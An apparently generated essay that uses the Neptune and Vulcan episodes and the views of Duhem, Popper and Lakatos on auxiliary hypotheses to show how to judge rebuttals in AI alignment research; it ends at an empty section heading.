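# Neptune, Vulcan and other historical auxiliary hypotheses as guides to judging rebuttals in AI alignment

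## What is an auxiliary hypothesis, and when does a failed prediction refute a theory?

An auxiliary hypothesis is an assumption, other than the theory under test, that scientists need in order to derive a prediction from that theory. When the prediction fails, they can blame the theory, or they can blame one of these other assumptions and keep the theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers twice kept Newton's theory of gravitation in this way. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in September 1846 observers found that planet, Neptune, near the predicted place. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) recounts that only general relativity,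 the theory with which Einstein replaced Newton's, explained Mercury's motion.

An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what a theory and its auxiliary hypotheses predict. Rescuing a theory means keeping it by changing or adding an auxiliary hypothesis. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, do the same when an experiment goes badly for a method and they defend the method by blaming something else in the experiment. Deciding whether to believe them is the same kind of problem astronomers faced in deciding whether to keep looking for Vulcan.

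### What a wrong prediction proves

Write T for the theory, A1 to An for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the predicted observation. The argument from a failed prediction then runs:

- If T and A1 and A2 … and An are all true, then O is true.
- O is false.
- Therefore at least one of T, A1, A2 … An is false.

Logicians call this form of argument *modus tollens*. It is valid, but its conclusion is weak, because it shows only that the theory or at least one of the auxiliaries is false. With one theory and six auxiliaries, there are 127 different combinations of hypotheses that could be the false ones.

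Take the position of a planet on a given night. In Newton's theory the acceleration of planet *i* is

a_i = Σ_j G m_j (r_j − r_i) / |r_j − r_i|³

where r is a body's position, m its mass and G a constant, and the sum runs over every other body that pulls on the planet. The theory fixes the form of this expression: the pull grows with mass and falls off with the square of the distance. It contains no list of bodies and no masses. Astronomers have to bring those from elsewhere, and they need several more assumptions to get from an acceleration to a point of light in a telescope.

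| | Auxiliary hypothesis | What a defender of Newton can reply if the planet is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The Sun and the known planets are the only bodies that pull on it noticeably | There is another body |
| A2 | The astronomer has the right masses for them | Saturn is heavier than people thought |
| A3 | Older observations give the planet's true starting position and speed | One of the old observations is faulty |
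| A4 | Gravity is the only force at work | A thin gas is slowing the planet |
| A5 | The telescope and clock are sound, and the corrections for the atmosphere are right | The instrument or the correction is off |
| A6 | The arithmetic is free of mistakes and the approximations are close enough | Someone should redo the calculation |

A5 involves more theory than it appears to. In "Physical Theory and Experiment", a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), the French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that comparing calculated with observed planetary motions draws on optics, the theory of gases and the theory of heat, because astronomers rely on all of these when they build a telescope, adjust it and allow for the bending of light in the air.

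Which statement counts as the theory and which as an auxiliary is also partly a matter of choice. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1968) imagined radio astronomers whose measurements of distant satellites' orbits contradict the best theory of gravity. They could conclude that the theory of gravity is wrong, or they could trust it and conclude that something is wrong with radio-optics, the theory behind their telescope. Lakatos wrote that the same measurement refutes either theory if the astronomers take the other for granted.

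A1 and A4 are both claims that nothing else relevant exists anywhere, which no finite set of observations can establish. A determined defender can therefore keep rescuing the theory by proposing that something not yet observed caused the prediction to fail.

### Duhem's "good sense"

Duhem concluded that an experiment in physics can refute only a whole group of hypotheses, never one of them alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem thesis, or the Duhem–Quine thesis when they combine it with the broader views of the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness lies from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one.

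Duhem's main example was the speed of light. Newton had taken light to be a stream of tiny projectiles, and his optics implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured both speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, expected it to settle what light is, but Duhem thought it showed only that Newton's system as a whole was wrong somewhere. The mistake could have been in the assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles, and he thought physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had wanted to.

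After Foucault's result, nobody tried to save the theory that light consists of projectiles, and Duhem thought they were right not to. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the theory for years with one correction after another, but he then gave it up. Logic did not require him to. Duhem thought Biot would have lacked "good sense" (*bon sens*) if he had continued, and that good sense decides such cases when logic cannot.

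Another of Duhem's examples best shows what physicists weigh when they use good sense. Suppose a careful measurement shows a falling body accelerating slightly unevenly, where theory requires constant acceleration. Physicists blame air resistance, because giving up the law would bring down a large and successful body of theory and because such corrections have worked many times before. Duhem accepted both reasons but showed that the same habit can mislead. Physicists long attributed the spreading of light at the edges of objects to some source of error, because they were sure that light travels in straight lines. Optics made remarkable progress once they stopped explaining the effect away.

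So good sense has some content, but it is hard to apply to an unresolved dispute. Duhem admitted that its reasons are vague, that they do not strike everyone at the same time, and that each camp in a long quarrel will claim good sense for itself. He proposed a moral remedy, that a physicist must also be "an impartial and faithful judge," because vanity makes physicists indulgent towards their own system and severe towards other people's. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help an outsider tell which camp has followed it.

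### When a rescue counts as progress

Karl Popper wanted a rule to replace individual judgment. He started from a worry about theories that could fit any case. In 1919 he described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, citing his "thousandfold experience." Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory, which implied that stars near the Sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. If the photographs had shown no displacement, the theory would have been in serious trouble. In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, Popper (1962) granted that people can always save a theory by adding a new assumption, but argued that doing so lowers or destroys the theory's scientific standing.

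In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed that scientists may rescue a theory with an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system easier to refute than before. The hypothesis must therefore rule out something that the old theory allowed. His example of an acceptable hypothesis was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from occupying the same state. His example of an unacceptable one was the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. It held that bodies moving through the ether, the supposed medium of light, shrink by just enough to hide an effect that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to find. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no testable consequences. After the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that this was a mistake, Popper conceded the point in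 a footnote and claimed only that the hypothesis is less testable than Einstein's special relativity.

That footnote matters because Popper, who made testability the criterion, misjudged it in his own main example. His rule had allowed for degrees of testability from the start, yet he had classed this hypothesis as having no testable consequences. Philosophers call a rescue "ad hoc" when it explains the anomaly and has nothing else to recommend it, but they define the term in several ways. On Popper's later view, a rescue can be more or less ad hoc.

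Popper also listed other ways to protect a theory from a failed prediction, and these appear in arguments about AI too. Defenders can change what a term means without saying so, or question the competence of the experimenter or of the theorist who derived the prediction. The only move he considered harmless was to suggest that a single measurement was an error when nobody could repeat it. To guard against the others, he recommended that people agree in advance which results would count as a refutation.

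Lakatos thought this misdescribed how good scientists behave. "Scientists have thick skins," he said in a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973). When facts contradict a theory, they invent a hypothesis to rescue it or turn to another problem. He had made the point earlier, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, with a story about an imaginary Newtonian. A small planet strays from its path. The Newtonian blames an unseen planet and has a bigger telescope built, which finds nothing. He then suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, but a satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. No field is found either, and still nobody counts this as a refutation of Newton.

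Lakatos therefore judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme has a hard core, the claims that its supporters have decided not to give up; for the Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core lies a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, and when a prediction fails, supporters change the belt. What matters is the kind of change:

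- A series of changes is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts some novel fact, one that was unexpected or even impossible on earlier knowledge.
- It is *empirically progressive* if observation also bears out some of those predictions.
- It is *progressive* if it is both, and *degenerating* if it is not.

In a degenerating programme, supporters devise new hypotheses only to accommodate known facts. Like Popper's rule, this criterion requires an independent test of each new hypothesis, using evidence other than the anomaly that prompted it.

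The story of the straying planet shows that the first condition is easy to meet. Each step predicts something new (a planet, a cloud, a magnetic field), so the series is theoretically progressive throughout, even though every search finds nothing. Lakatos accepted this. When he returned to the story later in the essay, he treated it as a success, but only by supposing that observation eventually confirms every prediction. A series' success therefore depends on the second condition, for which he set no deadline. He required only that a programme score a success "every now and then", and he warned that a young one may need decades. He thought people could honestly stick to a degenerating programme, provided that its record stays public. He also thought that no experiment could refute a theory until a better one was available, one that explains what the old theory explained and correctly predicts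 something more.

A second difficulty, which Lakatos acknowledged, is that a defender could satisfy the definitions by adding an unrelated but true prediction to a failing theory. To rule this out, he had to require that an addition be more closely connected to the original theory, and he conceded that this brings back a little of Duhem's appeal to simplicity.

The missing deadline is the more serious gap for anyone judging a dispute that is still open. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) notes that the state of a programme becomes really clear only in hindsight, although Lakatos once also hoped to use his distinction in arguments about current research.

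### Alignment rebuttals, and the parallels people have drawn

An alignment rebuttal is a reply that defends an alignment method or claim against a damaging result. Suppose researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They increase the strength of a feature that seems to stand for politeness, but the model becomes no politer. A defender of SAEs answers that the researchers chose the wrong feature. In the notation above, T is the claim that SAE features are a good way to control a model, O is the predicted increase in politeness, and the defender has given up the auxiliary hypothesis that this feature was the right one. The reply may well be true, but so far it explains only the bad result. If the defender adds a rule for finding the right feature, other researchers can test the rule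 on new cases.

Duhem, Popper and Lakatos did not write about AI, so judging such replies by their standards extends their work. Others have extended it in a similar way to unsettled questions in physics. Lahav, a cosmologist, and Massimi, a philosopher, ask whether puzzling observations of the universe should be explained by something new in it or by a new theory of gravity. They arrange old and new cases in a table, and the table below gives the substance of theirs.

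| Phenomenon | New entity | New theory |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Uranus | Neptune | Bessel's idea that gravity varies from body to body (failed) |
| Orbit of Mercury | Vulcan (failed) | General relativity |
| Beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron | The neutrino, a new particle | Angular momentum not conserved (failed) |
| Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit too fast | Dark matter? | A modified law of gravity or motion? |
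| The expansion of the universe is speeding up | Dark energy? | Modified general relativity? |

The table is only an analogy. Its first three rows record how old disputes ended, and an astronomer in 1850 could not have used them to choose the right column. Lahav and Massimi acknowledge this. They favour keeping general relativity for now, because it has strong support elsewhere and because astronomers can measure the effects of dark energy by several separate techniques. But they expect only hindsight to settle the matter, and they wonder whether "good sense" is all that anyone has.

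Comparisons with AI research are fewer and looser. In the blog post *Alignment's phlogiston*, Angelou likens alignment to alchemy, whose practitioners shared an aim but were deeply confused about their methods. Chemists once believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, and Angelou suggests that alignment may need to find its own phlogiston on the way to its own oxygen. The post treats phlogiston as a wrong idea that was useful in the development of a mature science, and its argument does not draw on the repairs chemists made to save it. Angelou calls the post a "quick and dirty reaction." It too offers an analogy and does not test any alignment result or rebuttal.

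*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses Lakatos's terms to describe how an AI system might revise its own model of the world, rather than how researchers defend a claim. The system's architecture is the hard core, and its learned parameters are the protective belt, which ordinary training adjusts to absorb errors. The paper's remark that errors shift from module to module until diagnostic tests isolate the faulty one also applies to researchers' claims. Duhem's physicist had to work like a doctor, who can't take the patient apart, but people who build AI systems can often swap out one component and run the experiment again, as a watchmaker would. When they can, a defender who blames a particular auxiliary hypothesis has less excuse for leaving it unchecked.

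## Why did an unseen planet turn out to explain the motion of Uranus?

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but astronomers had recorded it nearly twenty times since 1690, each time mistaking it for a star. Uranus takes 84 years to circle the Sun, so these old sightings covered a stretch of its orbit that nobody could observe again for decades. Alexis Bouvard wanted to use them to calculate new tables of the planet's motion. He allowed for the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn but still could not find an orbit that fitted both the old sightings and those made since 1781. The tables he published in 1821 used only the later sightings.

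Bouvard's tables started well but soon went wrong too. Astronomers measure such errors in arcseconds. A degree contains 3,600 of them, and the full Moon is about 1,800 across. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* gives the error of the earlier tables as 76 arcseconds for 1819. By 1832 Uranus was about 30 arcseconds from the place Bouvard's tables predicted, according to Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo (2024), in *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*. By 1846 the error exceeded 120 arcseconds and was still growing, as Adams recalled in *John Couch Adams' account of the discovery of Neptune*. That angle was too small to see without a telescope, but far larger than a careful observer's measurement error.

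George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, reported in 1838 that Uranus was also farther from the Sun than the tables implied. A planet's distance is much harder to measure than its direction, and Airy came to believe that any explanation had to account for the distance error.

### What else could have been wrong

In 1821, Bouvard reasonably suspected that the old observations of Uranus were inaccurate, since the early observers had poorer instruments and did not know they were looking at a planet. But this could not explain why his tables later failed to match new observations made with the best instruments available. Adams also pointed out that the old sightings, apart from the one of 1690, supported one another.

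The mistake could also have been in the calculation. In 1837 Airy told Bouvard's nephew Eugène that he leaned towards blaming the calculated pulls of the known planets (the letter is in DIO's *Selected Excerpts of Correspondence, Concerning the Discovery of Neptune*). In 1842 the French astronomer Charles Delaunay announced that the theory of Uranus lacked two terms. Le Verrier objected, and Delaunay conceded that Bouvard's tables already contained them implicitly. Le Verrier then redid the whole analysis in 1845 and 1846, as Laskar (2017) describes in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*. He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, corrected the old observations again and compared the theory with 262 modern observations. The error for 1845 shrank noticeably, but it was still much larger than observational error could explain.

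Three physical explanations did no better. Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, reviews them:

- A comet might have struck Uranus around 1781 and changed its orbit. One blow would have left the planet on a new but regular path, and Uranus kept departing from every path that astronomers calculated.
- A thin medium might have been slowing it down. This did not fit more than a century of observations.
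- A massive moon might have been tugging at it. A moon would make Uranus wobble in time with the moon's own short orbit, whereas the errors built up over decades.

That left the law of gravity, which some astronomers suggested does not hold exactly so far from the Sun. Friedrich Bessel suggested more specifically that attraction might depend on what bodies are made of as well as on their mass, so that Saturn's pull on Uranus could be stronger or weaker than its pull on other bodies implied. He tested this on Earth by swinging pendulums made of different materials, found no difference in how strongly the Earth attracted them, and came to favour an unknown planet instead.

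By 1846 nobody had refuted the vaguer suggestion that the law of gravitation might change with distance. Le Verrier called changing the law a last resort, to be considered only after every other cause had failed, because closer study had always ruled out such proposals before. Adams reasoned in the same way and complained that the rival hypotheses did not allow any exact calculation. Duhem accepted similar reasons for blaming air resistance when a body does not fall as predicted. These reasons justified trying the planet hypothesis first, but they were not evidence that the planet existed, and the same policy later led Le Verrier to the wrong explanation of Mercury's motion.

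The idea of an unseen planet was already old by then. Bouvard had favoured it, as his nephew reported in print in 1845. But for years nobody had given the planet a position or mass, so the hypothesis was as vague as its rivals, and an astronomer would have had good reasons to set it aside in 1840. Airy had doubted in 1834 that anyone could locate such a planet until astronomers had followed the irregularity through several revolutions of Uranus, which would have taken centuries.

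### Working backwards to a planet

Predicting how a known planet disturbs Uranus was laborious but routine. In 1843 Adams, who had just finished his degree at Cambridge, began work on the reverse problem of inferring an unknown planet from the disturbance it caused. Le Verrier independently took up the same problem in the summer of 1845. Both men took Newton's law as exact and the masses and orbits of the known planets as settled, and both assumed that the new planet moved in nearly the same plane as the others.

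For each date *t* at which someone had observed Uranus, the problem has this form:

δ(t) = C(t) + m · P(t)

Here δ is the residual, the observed position minus the calculated one, and C is the part of δ due to errors in the orbit astronomers had assigned to Uranus. The unknown planet has mass m, and P is the effect it would have on Uranus per unit of mass. P depends on the size, shape and orientation of the unknown planet's orbit and on the planet's position in it.

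C is there because nobody had ever observed Uranus undisturbed. Astronomers had fitted its orbit to positions that the unknown planet had already altered, so the fit had absorbed some of the disturbance. Krajnović, drawing on a 1990 analysis by Lai and colleagues, shows that Neptune's pull alone would account for a deviation of almost 550 arcseconds. In the early nineteenth century, a shift of about 500 arcseconds in Uranus's own orbit nearly cancelled this, leaving the 50 to 100 arcseconds that astronomers were trying to explain. Adams and Le Verrier therefore had to correct the orbit of Uranus and find the new planet in the same calculation.

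Adams, in *An Explanation of the observed Irregularities in the Motion of Uranus*, set out his procedure in November 1846:

1. He corrected the theory for known faults, including a revised mass for Jupiter, and listed what remained. The residuals swung from 92.7 arcseconds on one side of the calculated place in 1712 to 47.6 on the other in 1750, then back to 24.2 in 1804 and over to 66.6 in 1840.
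2. He averaged the modern observations in groups of three years, which gave him 21 equations, and added the old sightings except that of 1690.
3. He assumed that the new planet was on average twice as far from the Sun as Uranus.
4. He solved for the corrections to Uranus's orbit and for the planet's mass, its position, and the shape and orientation of its orbit, using least squares, a method that makes the sum of the squared leftover errors as small as possible.
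5. He looked at those leftover errors, changed the assumed distance and did it all again.

The distance in step 3 came from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it. The rule puts the planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units (AU, the Earth's mean distance from the Sun), with n rising by one from each planet to the next. It had fitted Uranus, at n = 6, and it put the next planet at 38.8 AU.

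Adams needed an assumption like this because a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in nearly the same way as a lighter one closer in, so the observations constrain mass and distance poorly when both are unknown. Laskar explains that the main effects of a distant planet are proportional to its mass and fall off with the cube of its distance. If someone puts the planet 20% too far away, about 73% more mass restores the effect, since 1.2³ ≈ 1.73.

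Changing Neptune's assumed mass could not make up for placing it in the wrong direction. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822, so Neptune pulled Uranus forwards before that year and backwards after it. The date of that change shows Neptune's direction, because a planet placed in the wrong direction would start to pull Uranus backwards in the wrong year.

With the planet included, Adams's errors between 1771 and 1840 fell to less than 2.4 arcseconds. He had so many quantities to adjust that a good fit was to be expected. The years after 1840 were more informative because he had left them out of his equations, and the errors there grew to 12.4 arcseconds by 1845. When he reduced the assumed distance by about 3%, the 1845 error fell to 10.2 arcseconds, and he correctly concluded that the planet must be closer still. In a letter to Airy of 2 September 1846, he extrapolated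 to a distance of about 33.6 AU, which was much nearer the truth, but the same extrapolation moved the planet's predicted longitude to 315°20′. DIO's *They Told The Story* notes that that longitude was about eleven degrees off.

Adams gave Airy a predicted longitude for the planet in the autumn of 1845. Airy asked whether the planet would also explain the error in Uranus's distance from the Sun, but Adams did not answer. In June 1846 Le Verrier published a longitude of 325°, give or take about ten degrees. Airy saw that it almost matched Adams's and sent Le Verrier the same question. Le Verrier promptly explained, and by July Airy was urging James Challis, the director of the Cambridge observatory, to search for the planet.

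The agreement between the two men was weaker evidence than it looked, since they had used much the same observations and assumed the same distance for the new planet. Airy's question, whether the planet also explained the error in Uranus's distance, was a better test because neither man had introduced the planet to explain that error. The solutions Adams eventually published did put Uranus about 0.007 AU farther out in 1840. But this evidence still came from Uranus, and only a telescope could provide evidence that didn't.

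### The night of 23 September 1846

Le Verrier presented his final results on 31 August. He now gave a full orbit, a mass and a position, and predicted that the planet would show a disc about 3.3 arcseconds wide, which would distinguish it from a star. French observers showed little interest. On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin observatory, and the letter arrived on the 23rd.

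Galle looked that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They first searched for a disc and found none. D'Arrest suggested comparing the sky with a chart, and they found a new one in the director's office, Carl Bremiker's *Hora XXI*, which covered the right area. Galle called out the stars he saw while d'Arrest checked them off. Shortly after midnight, Galle described an eighth-magnitude star, too faint for the naked eye, that d'Arrest could not find on the chart, and by the following night it had moved.

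Krajnović puts Le Verrier's predicted longitude for the night of the discovery at 325°58′ and Neptune's true longitude at 326°57′, a difference of 59 arcminutes, or just under one degree. Le Verrier's own comparison was 326°32′ against an observed 327°24′, a difference of 52 arcminutes. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would fall within one degree of Neptune about once in 180 attempts.

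The chart mattered because Neptune looks much like a star. Challis had been searching without *Hora XXI* since 29 July, listing the stars he saw on different nights to compare later. He recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August. When he compared those two nights, he stopped at the 39th star because he was satisfied that his method worked, so he never reached Neptune, which was the 49th.

Other observers had also recorded Neptune without recognizing it as a planet. Galileo did so more than two centuries earlier. In Munich, Johann von Lamont recorded it once in 1845 and twice in September 1846, the last time only twelve days before Galle found it. Jérôme Lalande's observatory in Paris recorded it on 8 and 10 May 1795, and the observers marked the entry as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have shifted. Since skilled observers could see Neptune and record it as a star, the absence of any reported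 planet before 1846 was very weak evidence against one.

### A happy accident?

Sears Cook Walker, at the US Naval Observatory in Washington, found Lalande's entry and used it to calculate Neptune's orbit from observations half a century apart. The orbit he published in February 1847 differed from those Le Verrier and Adams had predicted.

| | Le Verrier, August 1846 | Adams, second solution | Neptune |
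|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 1/9,300 | 1/6,700 | 1/19,400 |

Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, checked Walker's orbit and told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in March that Neptune was not the planet the calculations had predicted. He called Galle's discovery "a happy accident." *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery* (Kent, 2011) describes the quarrel that followed.

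Peirce had three serious arguments. First, Le Verrier had stated that the planet's mean distance from the Sun had to be between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, so by his own theory Neptune, at 30 AU, could not be the cause. Second, Neptune takes almost exactly twice as long as Uranus to complete an orbit, whereas the planet Le Verrier predicted, with a period of 217 years, would take about two and a half times as long. Near such simple ratios, the pulls recur at the same places in the orbit and build up, so the real and predicted planets would affect Uranus differently over the long run, and Le Verrier had not allowed for this. Third, *Neptune after one orbit* describes Peirce as holding that the two planets just happened to lie in nearly the same direction when Galle looked. Whitmore (2026), in *Legacy and Refinements*, estimates from their average speeds that they would have been 26 degrees apart fifty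 years later.

Some of the replies were merely indignant. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called Peirce's claim monstrous and a disservice to astronomy. Adams said that Peirce misunderstood planetary perturbations. But Airy accepted that Peirce had shown Le Verrier's orbit to be wrong, and Carl Friedrich Gauss thought well of the American work.

Le Verrier gave his fullest defence in 1848, in reply to the French critic Jacques Babinet. Babinet had told the Paris Academy that nobody still believed Neptune was the planet Le Verrier had calculated, and had proposed another planet, Hyperion, to explain the difference between the two. Le Verrier answered that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between 1812 and 1842, so the motion of Uranus could be used to work out where Neptune was in those years but not where it would be long afterwards. He had put the planet a little too far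 away and made it a little too heavy, and the two errors had offset each other. Nothing could have offset an error in its direction, so he had got the direction right. He said his calculated positions were never wrong by more than seven and a half degrees over eighty years.

The orbit Le Verrier published supports him on this. It was too large but also too elongated, and it brought his planet closest to the Sun in about 1826, in the middle of the period that mattered. The planet would then have been about 32 AU from the Sun and moving at about 2.07 degrees a year, against 2.18 for Neptune. The wrong shape largely made up for the wrong size in those years because Le Verrier had fitted the orbit to the disturbances in Uranus's motion during that time. Peirce was right about the orbit, and Le Verrier's limits on the distance were overconfident, but Peirce was wrong to treat the direction as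 a coincidence.

Le Verrier still had to solve the problem, but lucky timing made it solvable. According to Ohio State University's *Astronomy 161*, Uranus happened to pass Neptune between 1781 and the 1840s, when the pull between them was strongest. Had the two been on opposite sides of the Sun in those decades, there would have been no measurable disturbance in Uranus's motion.

Neptune's moon Triton helped astronomers test whether Neptune really explains the motion of Uranus, which is a separate question from how well anyone predicted Neptune's orbit. William Lassell discovered Triton on 10 October 1846. The speed of a moon depends on the mass of its planet, so astronomers could use Triton to calculate Neptune's mass without using Uranus. Neptune turned out to have about half the mass that Le Verrier had given it. When Peirce put a mass obtained in this way into the calculation, along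 with the true orbit, he found that Neptune did account for the irregularities in Uranus's motion, and even for the sighting of 1690, which both of Adams's solutions had missed by more than 40 arcseconds. Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo have since simulated the solar system from 1781 with and without Neptune, and the difference in Uranus's position matches the errors that astronomers recorded in the 1830s.

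They applied a similar check to Pluto, whose discovery does fit Peirce's phrase. Percival Lowell believed that small irregularities remained in the orbits of Uranus and Neptune, and early in the twentieth century he began searching for a planet that would explain them. Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto at Lowell's observatory in 1930. But over a whole orbit of Neptune, Pluto and its moon Charon shift Neptune's position by only a few thousandths of an arcsecond, far too little to have caused the irregularities Lowell had in mind.

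## Why did the same reasoning fail for Mercury?

Le Verrier was working on Mercury before he turned to Uranus. Mercury is hard to observe because it never appears far from the Sun. The most precise evidence about its motion comes from transits, when it crosses the Sun's face and observers can time when it touches the edge. Astronomers had often predicted these transits badly. Lalande's tables predicted the 1786 transit 53 minutes too early, and all but one of the astronomers in Paris left their telescopes too soon, as Sheehan and Misch (2016) recount in *A special centennial*.

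Le Verrier predicted the transit of May 1845 much more accurately. An observer in Cincinnati saw Mercury reach the Sun within 16 seconds of the calculated time. Le Verrier was still dissatisfied and stopped the printing of his tables. Part of the problem was an inaccurate account of the Earth's orbit, since any error in the Earth's motion produces an apparent error in Mercury's. He corrected that first, and published his finished theory of Mercury in 1859, thirteen years after the discovery of Neptune.

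### An orbit that turns too fast

A planet's perihelion is the point of its orbit nearest the Sun. If Newton's law is exact and a perfectly round Sun is the only body pulling on a planet, the planet retraces the same ellipse for ever and its perihelion stays where it is. The pulls of the other planets slowly turn Mercury's ellipse, so each perihelion falls slightly farther round than the last. Astronomers call this the perihelion advance. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, reproduce a twentieth-century breakdown of it by the astronomer G. M. Clemence:

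| Cause | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow swing of the Earth's axis, which moves the direction from which astronomers measure | 5,025.6 |
| Venus | 277.9 |
| Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Earth | 90.0 |
| All other planets | 10.0 |
| Slight flattening of the Sun | 0.01 |
| Sum | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained by Newton's theory | 42.6 |

*Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) gives Le Verrier's own total for the planets as 526.7 arcseconds. He tested his theory against 397 measurements of Mercury's position made in Paris and 21 transit observations from 1697 to 1848. The transit observations disagreed with the theory by up to several minutes, and he could not believe that observers as experienced as Lalande and Cassini had made such mistakes.

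The errors also followed a pattern. Transits of Mercury occur only in November and May. *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011) explains that the November transits needed small corrections, while the May ones needed much larger corrections that grew with time. A gradual change in the shape of the orbit might have contributed to this trend, but Le Verrier used the Paris measurements to discount it and attributed the whole trend to the turning of the orbit. Once he added 38 arcseconds a century to the calculated advance, every transit fitted to within about an arcsecond, and most to within half an arcsecond.

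The simplest repair was to make Venus about a tenth heavier, which would have removed the discrepancy. Venus has no moon, so astronomers could not work out its mass as directly as they did Neptune's. But Venus's pull also slowly changes the angle between the Earth's equator and its orbit. Laskar quotes the 1859 letter in which Le Verrier rejected a heavier Venus because it would change that angle faster than observations allowed.

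The anomaly itself was real. In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the analysis with transits from 1677 to 1881 and raised the estimate of the unexplained part to 43 arcseconds.

### A planet that someone should have seen

Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus and proposed an unseen mass between Mercury and the Sun. It had to be heavy enough to rotate Mercury's orbit, but not so heavy that it noticeably tilted that orbit or disturbed Venus and Earth.

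He had far less to work with than in 1846. Neptune had pulled Uranus forwards and then backwards, and the date of the change revealed Neptune's direction. Mercury's orbit turned at a steady rate, which gave him only one number. Suppose the unseen matter forms a ring of mass *m* and radius *r*, well inside Mercury's orbit. (A single planet has much the same effect over many circuits.) The extra advance in each orbit of Mercury is then roughly

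(3π/2) · (m/M) · (r/a)²

where M is the Sun's mass and a is Mercury's mean distance from the Sun. The observed advance therefore fixes only the product m·r². A light ring far from the Sun would do as well as a heavy one close in, and nothing in the number shows where a single planet would be on a given night.

At 0.17 AU from the Sun, the planet would have needed about as much mass as Mercury. Le Verrier saw immediately that such a planet would outshine Mercury, so people should have noticed it during total eclipses, when the sky around the Sun goes dark, or seen it cross the Sun's face. In his 1859 letter to the astronomer Hervé Faye, he therefore preferred a ring of small bodies, each too faint to have attracted attention. This explained the lack of sightings but made the hypothesis harder to test, because a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence against a swarm of faint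 objects. He asked astronomers to examine even the smallest spots on the Sun in case one was a body in transit, and Faye recommended searching during eclipses.

### Lescarbault's spot

In December 1859 Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small black spot move across the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier was suspicious because Lescarbault had waited nine months to report it. On 31 December he visited Lescarbault unannounced, questioned him, inspected his instruments and was convinced. Two days later he reported the sighting to the Paris Academy. From Lescarbault's rough measurements, Le Verrier calculated that the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan, orbited about 0.14 AU from the Sun with a period of just under 20 days.

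But this planet was too light to explain Mercury's motion. From the size of the spot, and assuming the body was as dense as Mercury, Le Verrier estimated its mass at about a seventeenth of Mercury's. Because the required mass rises as the orbit shrinks, a single planet at 0.14 AU would have needed about one and a half times Mercury's mass, some 25 times that of Lescarbault's object. Lazutkina (2017), in *Theoretical terms and theoretical objects of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artefacts*, notes that Le Verrier admitted the object was too light but still firmly believed in Vulcan. He could have supposed it was one of many bodies, but nearly all of the required mass would still have been missing.

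Emmanuel Liais, a French astronomer working in Brazil, said he had been observing the Sun at the same moment as Lescarbault and had seen nothing unusual. Liais disliked Le Verrier, so his account was open to question too. Sheehan and Misch conclude that nobody knows what Lescarbault saw.

Vulcan's calculated orbit would have taken it across the Sun about three times every two years. The German amateur Heinrich Schwabe had looked for such a planet on every clear day from 1826 to 1843 and had not found one. Le Verrier announced dates for transits, and when Vulcan failed to appear, he adjusted the orbit to incorporate other people's reports of strange spots and announced new dates. These reports were a weak basis for calculation. After two men in Manchester saw a spot in March 1862, one astronomer used their accounts to derive an orbital period of seventeen and a half days, and another derived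 nearly twenty.

Each announced transit was an independent test of Vulcan, and Vulcan failed them all. Le Verrier treated every failure as a reason to correct the orbit, and he still believed in the planet when he died in 1877.

### Eclipses and photographs

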